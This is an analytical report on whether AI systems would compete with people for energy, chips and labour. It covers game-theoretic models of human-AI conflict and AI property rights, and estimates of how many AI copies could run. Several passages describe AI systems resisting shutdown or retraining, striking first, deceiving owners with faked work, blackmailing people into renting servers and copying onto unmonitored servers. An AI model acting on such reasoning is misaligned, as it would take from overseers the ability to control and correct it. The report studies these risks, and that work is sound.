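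These machines help people produce things and are not trying to replace them. People lose out because making more machines uses so much electricity.

### Why a better worker might hire a worse one

The economist Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a task while giving up less other work than someone else would. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary will still employ the secretary, because typing would take time away from his deals.

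An AI system can be copied, so it is more likely to be limited by computing power than by time, which is what limits a venture capitalist. Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could do $1,000 worth of medical work in an hour, while a human doctor could do $200 worth. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour, using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less. The AI therefore does the engineering and the human sees the patients, even though the AI's medical work would be worth five times as much per hour.

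Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this to an AI system that works for itself. Their example is a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, and which must decide whether to maintain its own servers or hire people to do it. Suppose the system can complete 10 repairs by using an hour of chip time to steer a robot, and a human technician can complete 2 in an hour. Hiring her for an hour saves the system 0.2 chip-hours, which it can use to search for primes. It gains from the deal only if her pay and upkeep use less than 0.2 chip-hours' worth of whatever resource is limiting its work.

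### A shortage of chips or a shortage of energy

If chips are the binding constraint, the resource whose shortage limits what the system can do next, the system gains by hiring the technician. She doesn't use AI chips to live, and the system can give her food, electricity, or a vaccine formula that took little computing to find in exchange for her work. Even if the robot improved to 1,000 repairs per chip-hour, hiring her would still save 0.002 chip-hours and use almost none.

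Now suppose that chips are plentiful but energy is scarce. If a chip-hour takes one kilowatt-hour of energy, the technician's hour of work saves 0.2 kilowatt-hours. A typical adult eats about 2.8 kilowatt-hours of food a day, or 0.35 for each hour of an eight-hour shift. That is already more than she saves, without counting the energy used to heat her home or farm her food. The system would do better to repair its own servers, and each improvement in the robot makes employing her less worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein accept this, writing that an energy-constrained AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people "starve in the dark".

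Their two conditions for lasting trade are that the system's work is limited by something human labour hardly uses, and that the system always has something valuable to do with a little more of it. An endless supply of undiscovered primes meets the second condition, but whether the first holds depends on the state of chip factories and power grids. (Trade would also require a system to be able to keep what it earns, and the authors want to give AI systems contract and property rights in order to make conflict less attractive.)

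Smith admits that a shortage of chips could turn into a shortage of energy if factories could make more chips just by using more energy, but he doubts that they can. By a rule of thumb known as Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have not changed much over time, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce. This is reasonable evidence about the past few decades, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI systems design the factories and robots build them. In any case, every new chip needs electricity to run.

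Even a lasting shortage of chips might not ensure that people earn enough to live on. In a forum discussion, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter objects that comparative advantage alone "doesn't mean you get to eat". If the technician saves the system 0.002 chip-hours, it will pay her at most the value of those chip-hours, and nothing in the theory guarantees that this buys a day's food. Smith replies to a similar objection that as AI makes society richer, the value of a chip-hour will keep rising without limit. That would raise her pay in money, but how much she could buy with it depends on whether the same boom has also driven up the price of land and power.

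The two sides mean different things when they say human labour keeps its value. Smith shows that it can be worth something as long as AI has a limit of its own. His critics ask whether it would be worth enough to keep a person alive. On Korinek's island, a person's labour was worth only a quarter of what that person needed.

### The fate of the horse

The horse is the usual example of labour that lost its value. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but this did not save them when motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that horses needed stables on expensive urban land and a great deal of human care, and people found more profitable uses for the land and the labour. Feed was not the problem, since calories were getting cheaper. He thinks the equivalent scarce resource for humans and AI is energy. Its price might rise until people could not afford fuel or even food.

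Unlike horses, people own the land and the power stations, and in many countries they elect the government. Smith expects most governments to limit or tax AI's use of energy if lives are at stake, though his own historical examples are less reassuring. Agribusiness takes most of the water of the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In a 2026 introduction to the essay, he says the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and he supports some legal limit on data centres.

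The economist Luis Garicano also objects to the comparison. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that for humans to be displaced as horses were, three things must be true at once. AI must be autonomous, meaning it can complete a task without any human act. There must be more computing power than tasks to use it on. And it must cost too much to create new tasks, which involves specifying a job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for.

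Suppose a completed task is worth $100 and AI completes 80% of the tasks it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a task costs $30, firms will keep preparing more until every chip is in use. Computing power then has a price, and people can earn money by saving some of it. If preparing a task costs $90, firms prepare none, chips sit idle, and autonomous AI displaces everyone who knows less than it does. But if AI is not autonomous, each task still needs a person, so income goes to people even when computing power is free. Garicano's example is radiology, where liability and the variety of real cases keep a human in the job. As a result, demand for radiologists and their wages have reached record levels, even though Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them.

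Autonomy affects competition in the labour market. In Garicano's model, who gets paid once computing power is cheap depends on whether AI can work autonomously, and a rule that a person must sign off on each medical scan protects that person's income as well as the patient. The model leaves out energy, food and land, so we can use it to work out when people would lose their jobs but not when they would be unable to live.

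### Electricity in 2026

Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and only part of that was for AI. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their use at 485 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports world consumption of 28,600 terawatt-hours that year.

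Data centres' share of electricity use is small but growing quickly. Their demand rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The trade publication Enlit reports a 50% rise for AI-focused data centres. From these totals, data centres accounted for roughly a twelfth of the year's growth in electricity use. The IEA had projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its newer *World Energy Outlook*, covered in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), raises this to 1,000 and attributes about three quarters of the growth in data centre demand to AI. AI data centres would then use an extra 350 terawatt-hours a year, more than Great Britain consumes, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

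Worldwide, these figures don't suggest a contest for survival. The supply of electricity can also grow, whereas it is fixed in Ely and Szentes' model. Infobae reports that the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity over the next decade, after adding 5,000 in the last one. In the United States, developers plan about 180 gigawatts of gas-fired plants linked to data centres, which TRT Haber compares to nearly all the gas capacity in the European Union.

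Local shortages are more serious. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can currently supply, though the IEA does not expect companies to build them all. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, including power plants and storage as well as large consumers. A household in Northern Virginia may well compete with a data centre for electricity even though there is plenty worldwide.

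Both energy and chips currently limit AI's growth. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks, along with memory chips and advanced packaging, the process of assembling chips into a working unit. The agency expects shortages of chip components and power equipment to last for years, and its projection of electricity use accounts for the resulting construction delays. Because both limits apply, we can't yet say that AI is in either the comfortable case or the dangerous one.

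People still decide how much electricity AI gets. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were set to spend 75% more in 2026. The IEA says the pace of growth will depend partly on the returns investors expect. AI systems have no money of their own to bid for electricity. They are legally their companies' property, and as Salib and Goldstein point out, an owner can take whatever a system earns. Households therefore compete for electricity with companies that expect to make money from AI. Korinek might see less of a difference between these companies and AI systems. He suggests that high-tech corporations are themselves early examples of artificial agents, absorbing huge sums to improve themselves while their shareholders have little control.

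### Seven models and one shared channel

AI systems can also interfere with each other, which can harm the people who depend on them. The physicist Neil Johnson tested this with very small language models that could run inside a device without an internet connection. One of his examples is a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers share a wireless channel. If too many transmit at once, a critical alert may arrive late.

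Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gave seven agents a shared resource that between one and six of them could use at a time. The agents had no information about this capacity or the number of other agents. In each round, an agent's language model received a list of how many agents had recently tried to use the resource and predicted the next number. A separate program, which had access to the capacity, turned the prediction into a probability of trying. Each agent had a disposition that determined how far it followed its model's prediction or went against it. If demand stayed within capacity, the agents that had tried scored a point and the others lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the agents that had held back scored the point instead.

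Johnson compared increasingly sophisticated groups of agents. The simplest agents tossed a weighted coin. The more advanced groups combined different language models with dispositions that changed over time. In the most advanced, agents could also sense one another and form factions, typically two opposing factions of three and one loner. The advanced groups hardly ever overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about half of the agents, but they did worse than the coin-tossers when there was less room. With room for only one agent, the group with factions overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with a calculated rate of about 26% for the coin-tossers.

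The comparison favors the coin-tossers because Johnson set the odds of each toss so that average demand would exactly match capacity, which solved much of the problem for them in advance. He also reports that some agents benefited from the chaos, winning 84% of the time in the group with factions when only one agent could use the resource. But more than nine rounds in ten were overloaded, so most of those wins must have come from holding back while others collided, which means the winners seldom got the resource.

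Competition requires only that agents leave each other with less, and these agents did, although none had any reason to harm another or could have detected that it was part of a shortage. More capable models may not avoid the problem. Johnson says that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at the same game than smaller models. He recommends that designers compare capacity with the number of devices beforehand. For seven electric cars and two charging points, he suggests identical, cheap software, and for seven cars and five charging points, a variety of models that learn.

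## Would an AI system with resources gain more from trade or from conflict?

The third premise is that an AI system that wants the same scarce resources as humans would do better by taking them than by sharing or trading. Whether this is true depends on what the system could win by force, what it would lose in a fight and how much it would gain from future trade. Similarly, two companies that want the last copper shipment of the month can bid against each other, agree to split it, or steal it. They seldom steal, because theft is risky and ruins future business.

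Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, have worked this out in the most detail. Their prime-hunting system hired a human technician because it had better uses for its own chips. The rest of their article examines whether the system would honour such deals or turn on the people it made them with.

### Conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and moderate power

Salib and Goldstein think an AI system could enter a catastrophic conflict with people if its goals conflict with theirs, it can reason strategically, and it has at least moderate power.

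An AI system could come into conflict with its owner even if its goals aren't hostile. Suppose its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, and the owner could replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner will want the replacement, which gives the old system a reason to resist. Conflict could arise even without misalignment. If two rival groups of people each built a system that served them faithfully, the systems would be rivals too.

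Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will decide and planning accordingly. A system without it wouldn't foresee that its owner might switch it off, so the owner could easily do it. CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, already shows some of this ability by persuading human players to form alliances and then breaking them.

Salib and Goldstein distinguish three levels of power. People can reliably control a low-power system, however much its interests conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system falls in the wide range between these and has some chance of escaping human control, but it could lose everything if it tries. They focus on this range because a low-power system can't win a conflict with humans and a high-power system may have no reason to avoid it.

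The company's purchasing system has little power as long as it depends on servers that the company pays for. Letting it place orders without approval wouldn't change this, but it might gain power if it became self-sufficient.

### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including switching it off or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs. Either side would try to disable the other permanently, since a partial attack would invite retaliation. The payoffs are as follows:

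| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

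The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If a successful attack were worth only 2,500, perhaps because it destroyed most of the world's data centres, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

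They also argue that current law gives both sides an incentive to attack. An AI company owns its system and everything the system earns, so any time the system spends on its own goals is a loss to the company. If the system resisted being switched off, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. The company would gain from the shutdown, but everyone would bear the risk of retaliation.

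### Threats and minimal rights

Threatening an AI system with a fine or even deletion won't deter it from harming people if it already expects its owner to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose.

A government could instead give AI systems a right not to be deleted, while still letting owners make them work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get a payoff of 1,500 and its owners 3,500. The AI would obey because fighting would get it only 1,000, and the owners would exploit it because leaving it alone would get them only 3,000. This is stable only while humans exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could attack them and get 5,000.

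The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it from fighting, which would leave them with at most 2,999. They could get 3,000 by ignoring the AI, so no right of this kind would produce a stable peace. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since every concession leaves humans worse off.

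### Three points a round

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A court could then enforce an agreement to exchange a vaccine formula for computing time. It couldn't enforce a contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it.

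In their model of an ordinary deal, each side gets 3 if both keep their word and 1 if neither does. Without a court, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, so both cheat. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, each gets 2, so a party does better by keeping its word.

A successful attack earns 5,000 points but can happen only once, while trade earns each side three points every round. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001 points. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides therefore do best by continuing to trade.

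They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from people, who could not copy themselves or build machines to replace their trading partners, as an AI system might.

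### How much future trade is enough?

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a player that attacks gets 5,000 for the entire game, however much it has already earned. This is odd because attacking wouldn't make the AI forget the primes it had found or deprive people of the vaccines they had bought. If both sides keep their past gains, they should compare the value of an attack with the value of the trade still to come. If only ten deals remain, the 1,667 already completed give neither side a reason not to attack. Salib and Goldstein do say that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end.

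They ignore discounting, which means giving later gains less weight than earlier ones. They say in a note that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds required, but that is true only if the players are very patient. The following calculations are this report's own.

If each round has a fraction w of the previous round's weight, endless trade is worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

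This exceeds 5,000 only if w is greater than 0.9994, meaning that each round keeps more than 99.94% of the previous round's weight. At 99.9%, even endless trade is worth only 3,000.

Whether 99.94% is a demanding standard depends on how long a round lasts. If the parties make one deal a day, they need to value a deal a year from now at only about 80% of a deal today. If they make one deal a year, hardly any human investor would be patient enough. At a discount rate of 5% a year, endless trade is worth 21 times its annual gain, so conquest is the better choice only if it gains more than that.

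The weight also has to allow for the chance that trade will stop. A robot might take over the technician's job, or the owner might replace the AI. If both sides are perfectly patient but trade has a one in a thousand chance of stopping in each round, the weight is 99.9%.

### When each side fears the other

Salib and Goldstein concede that even when trade is valuable, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If one hunter expects the other to go after a hare, he should do the same. Likewise, an AI that would rather trade may attack because it thinks humans are about to attack.

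We can calculate how much suspicion this takes. (This is again the report's own calculation, using their payoffs.) Let q be the chance that the other side attacks, and let V be the value of lasting trade. An attacker expects 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q), while a trader expects V(1 − q), because a trader that suffers an attack gets nothing. Attack therefore pays when

1,000q > (V − 5,000)(1 − q)

| Value of lasting trade (V) | Attack pays if the chance of being attacked exceeds |
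|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 8,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

The first row is the value reached after 1,667 rounds. At that value, trade is worth more than conquest, but a one in a thousand chance of being attacked is enough to make conquest the better choice. If V is 6,000, a side that sees a 50% chance of the other attacking has no reason to prefer either option. If V is 10,000, a side should keep trading unless it is fairly sure the other will attack.

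Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is the natural choice when trade is worth far more than conflict, and the last row supports them. The small example in their appendix is less reassuring, because lasting trade is worth 12, a successful attack 10 and mutual attack 2, which puts the dividing line at exactly 50%.

They think law could reduce the suspicion. By granting property rights to AI systems that are still too weak to demand them, humans would give up income they could have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable. A government could later confiscate the property, but they point out that governments could also take almost everything from foreign companies and immigrants, who often can't vote, and seldom do so because they would lose the benefits of trade.

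### Dividing the pot

Another argument for peace is that war destroys resources. Suppose humans and AI systems are competing for a pot of resources, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the pot. Salib and Goldstein point out that each side can expect only half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the original pot. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is therefore better for both than fighting. This is the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

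In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the same model but is more pessimistic, arguing that the usual reasons bargaining fails would be especially strong between humans and AI systems.

One reason the two sides may fail to reach a deal is that they disagree about who would win a war. If war would destroy 20% of the disputed resources and the winner would take the rest, a side that thinks it has a 70% chance of winning expects to get 56% of the original total by fighting. When both sides think this, no division can give each of them that much. Agreement becomes impossible once both put their own chances above 62.5%.

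Such overconfidence is plausible. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war from which to estimate the odds. Nobody can infer from a high score on a multiple-choice test how a system would perform in a conflict, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. Goldstein also expects some people to see AI systems only as docile tools and so never think of bargaining with them.

### A shift in power

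Bargaining can fail even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, because those odds may change. Suppose everyone knows that the AI will later win nine times in ten. A war that leaves 80% of the pot would then give the AI 72% on average, so it would not accept less in a bargain. Humans could expect at most 28% later, compared with 40% from fighting now. The AI can promise to be generous, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

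An expected shift in power toward AI gives humans a reason to start a preventive war, and an AI that foresees one has a reason to strike first. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to prevent a similar shift. He expects AI power to grow as developers use more data and computing power, perhaps with sudden jumps, and as AI systems help improve other AI systems. Fearon has argued that rational parties may be able to bargain through a gradual shift, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous.

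The AI might be able to buy peace by paying in advance. Goldstein considers two rounds of bargaining, in which whoever wins a war in the first also takes the second. If each round has a pot of 100, fighting now gives humans 40 in each, or 80 in total. They could instead accept 52 now and 28 later, and the AI would also do better than by fighting. But suppose several later rounds follow the shift. Fighting then brings humans 40 in every round, whereas the best possible bargain gives them all 100 now and 28 in each later round. With more than five later rounds, no advance payment is large enough. (This extension is the report's own calculation.)

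Trade could also help. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid the problem of shifting power because they make both sides richer. In the single comparison of 28 with 40, humans are 12 points short. If trade added more than 12 points to the total, and war would destroy that gain, both sides would again prefer some bargain to fighting. But the AI would have to give humans nearly all of the gain at a time when it could demand most of it.

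Some bargains would shift power between humans and an AI. If the AI agreed to an off switch, humans would become stronger and could demand more from it. If humans allowed it to improve itself, it would become stronger and could demand more from them. Goldstein thinks disputes over such bargains would be unusually hard to settle. They are also disputes about autonomy, because they concern what an AI may do without human permission and whether humans can stop it.

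A war between humans and an AI system might be hard to limit. People have kept some wars from spreading by observing obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They also observe rules about civilians, partly because both sides have civilians to protect. An AI system might have no civilians, cities or territory to protect, in which case the two sides would share fewer limits.

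Humans might also fight each other before any AI system became powerful enough to take part. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to governments that can't trust each other's promises, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

### Sunlight and ants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2024 essay that a superintelligence would not spare Earth even a little sunlight. He was responding to people who are reassured by the size of the solar system. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence collecting solar energy would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune would be about $77, and that being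 able to afford to give you $77 is not a reason for Arnault to do it.

The essay also criticises the appeal to comparative advantage. Comparative advantage shows that both sides do better by trading than by having no dealings, but not that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land. An AI system might gain from hiring a technician and still gain more from using the energy that keeps her alive to run its chips.

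This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that gains from trade guarantee peace, but Salib and Goldstein don't assume this. Their model compares trade directly with conquest. They agree with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently powerful system could win with trivial losses and would gain nothing from human labour. But they don't think being much smarter than people would be enough to put a system in that position. It would also have to prevent people from destroying what it wanted to seize, and have no use for anything they could do more cheaply than it could.

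The Arnault comparison leaves out the kind of restraint that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank. Arnault presumably wouldn't kill a stranger for $77, even though he doesn't give strangers $77. Even slight concern for people might make a superintelligence give up such a tiny fraction of its energy.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in a 2023 essay, *We don't trade with ants*, that the main obstacle to trading with ants is that we can't tell them what we want or make an agreement with them. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often make the comparison with ants, and Goldstein makes a similar one when he says that strategic models of conflict have no application to "humans who step on ant-hills". Grace points out that ants could do many things we would trade for, such as cleaning places we can't reach or driving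 other insects away from crops. We couldn't get most of these services by forcing the ants or killing them.

Grace's argument shows that a great difference in power does not by itself make trade pointless. It is less useful for judging whether the weaker side survives. Even if we could hire ants to clean our pipes, a builder might still destroy their nest if the land was worth more than the cleaning, or buy a small robot that did the job better.

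### Could property rights pay for a takeover?

An AI system that could own property might use it to buy computing power, research, weapons or political influence, so rights meant to prevent conflict could end up funding it. Salib and Goldstein reply that the danger depends on how powerful the system already is.

They think rights would make little difference to the danger from a low-power system. If some extra money were enough to make a system a serious threat, it was probably not low-power, since it might also get money by persuading or deceiving people. Rights would make no difference to the danger from a high-power system because, as they put it, "We are dead either way." They expect conflict with a moderate-power system to be almost certain if it has no rights, so giving it rights can't make conflict more likely and would at worst delay it.

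They accept that delaying conflict could leave humans worse off. A moderate-power system might trade peacefully for years, grow rich and become a high-power system that no longer needs people. Humans would then have no chance of winning a war against it, though they would have had some chance earlier.

The reply therefore relies heavily on the claim that conflict is nearly certain without rights. Suppose, again using this report's own illustrative figures, that humans would lose half of the wars fought now but nine in ten of those fought after the AI has grown rich. If war is certain without rights, humans face a 50% chance of defeat, and granting rights improves their chances as long as it reduces the probability of war below about 56%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 40%, their chance of defeat is 20%, and rights help only if they reduce the probability of war below about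 22%. Someone who finds the original prisoner's dilemma too pessimistic might therefore reasonably reject the proposal.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. A system would not be allowed to spend its money on weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might have to report how it used its computing power, much as listed companies publish accounts. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the system to become uncontrollable, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to reproduction, self-improvement or comprehensive privacy.

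They also suggest making an attack riskier for the AI. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still be a deterrent. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, because an AI might need those chips far more than people do. But such threats have to be credible, and humans would need to keep the equipment out of the AI's reach.

### What the law allows now

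Salib and Goldstein explain that under current US law, an AI system cannot own property or make an enforceable contract on its own behalf. When the company's purchasing system orders steel, the contract is between the company and the supplier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form such a contract even if no person knows about the order.

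Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, the status that would allow a system to hold rights and duties of its own. Idaho's 2022 ban also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also state explicitly that AI systems cannot own property.

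These laws restrict ownership, but a company could still let software control all of its property. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could even set up a limited liability company whose rules require it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. If courts did, the software would control property that the company legally owned.

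The bans make it harder for an AI system to build wealth lawfully, but they also rule out the enforceable trade that Salib and Goldstein hope would make conflict less attractive. They would rather grant rights too early than too late, because legal change is slow and people may not notice exactly when a system reaches moderate power. Until legislatures change the law, an AI system could trade on its own account only with its owner's permission or with people willing to deal with it outside the law.

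## Must an AI system's resources exceed humanity's before it is a rival?

The fourth premise is that the AI system has enough resources to prevail if humans resist. People who make the claim often require the system to have more resources than humans do, without saying which humans. A purchasing system with a budget of $50 million controls more than almost any household but less than a medium-sized city. AI still uses very little compared with humanity as a whole, including less than 2% of the world's electricity. But software can multiply much faster than people can, and some writers think this would be enough for AI to catch up.

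### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He supposes that they work together to overthrow humanity and leaves aside why they would want to.

His count relies on training a model being far more expensive than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Whoever trained the system could then use the same computing power to run copies of it:

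10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough for roughly 317 million copies to work for one year. That number is about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. Karnofsky expects it to grow quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power.

The division is correct, but the inputs are rough. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that running a copy takes one tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. Using her central figure for that input alone would cut the count to 32 million, though he says that using her central figures throughout would raise the count. He also counts copies rather than working hours. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 317 million copies could work as many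 hours as 1.4 billion employees.

### The same count for GPT-5

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research institute Epoch AI, makes a similar calculation for a real model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It estimates that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, enough to perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, Karnofsky's training run would take more than 270 years.

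GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. So the chips could produce about 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. After also considering usage statistics, Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

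The table adds two other ways of counting workers on the same chips. One assumes a digital worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, which by a common estimate performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The other uses Karnofsky's figure for the cost of running one.

| Assumed cost of one worker | Workers OpenAI could run in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second (human brain) | 116,000 |
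| 10¹⁴ operations a second (Karnofsky) | 1.2 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Tokens at human thinking speed | 80 million |

The highest answer is nearly 700 times the lowest. The first two rows count copies running day and night, while the others count eight-hour days, but this accounts for only a factor of three.

The number of chips has also grown. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly half of them to run models. If nothing else changed, that would raise the estimate of 7 million workers to about 13 million. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks were together using the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. If they had all stopped research and used every chip to run something like GPT-5, they would have had about 90 million workers,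 or just under 2% of the world's working-age population.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If all five developers grew at that pace, the same calculation would give five billion workers in about three years. This extrapolates from one company's two best years, and it is doubtful because the IEA expects shortages of chip components and power equipment. Newer models may also use more computing power for each task.

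Forecasts for the next few years often assume fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects that by about 2027 a developer such as Anthropic, which he heads, could use the resources that trained a model to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Those copies could do as much thinking as 50 million people. But they would wait as long as anyone else for a steel delivery or a laboratory result, and Amodei acknowledges a similar physical limit.

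### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that AI can already do. In 2025, GPT-5 couldn't do many tasks however much computing power it used, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with it. Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming a system that can do anything a remote worker can. More chips alone would therefore not turn Epoch AI's 7 million workers into his 300 million copies.

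Counting heads also puts every copy on the same side, even if the copies work for rival companies. Karnofsky says in a note that AI systems could coordinate by emailing one another. Email would let them make plans, but they would also need a common goal.

He considers the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will keep one another in check. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. This is right if nearly all the systems turn against people, as his thought experiment supposes. If only a tenth of 300 million copies did so, the other 270 million could help find them and shut them down.

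The copies may also run on computers that their developer doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so an AI rebellion at either would have to survive those companies switching off the power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading developers. People could use those chips to run AI systems for their own defence, though a rogue system that broke in could also use them to run more copies of itself.

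### Too costly to stop

Karnofsky's scenario includes an early stage that requires much less than defeating everyone. If people realised that AI systems were plotting against them, they could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers were. The systems would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", somewhere they could safely run servers and make plans. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting the property, which would officially belong to humans. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were working hard for it.

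Karnofsky suggests that such a headquarters could acquire enough weapons and allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. A small country can deter attackers with fewer resources than the rest of the world, as long as attacking it would do them more harm than good.

An AI system could be a competitor, and a party to a conflict, with a tiny fraction of humanity's resources. Suppose a rogue system diverts $2 billion worth of electricity and computing power a year, and the only way to remove it is to close a large cloud provider for a month, at a cost of $50 billion. A government might put up with the theft for years. Salib and Goldstein's moderate-power systems are in this position. How soon a real system could reach it depends partly on whether systems can copy themselves onto unmonitored servers, an ability researchers have begun to measure.

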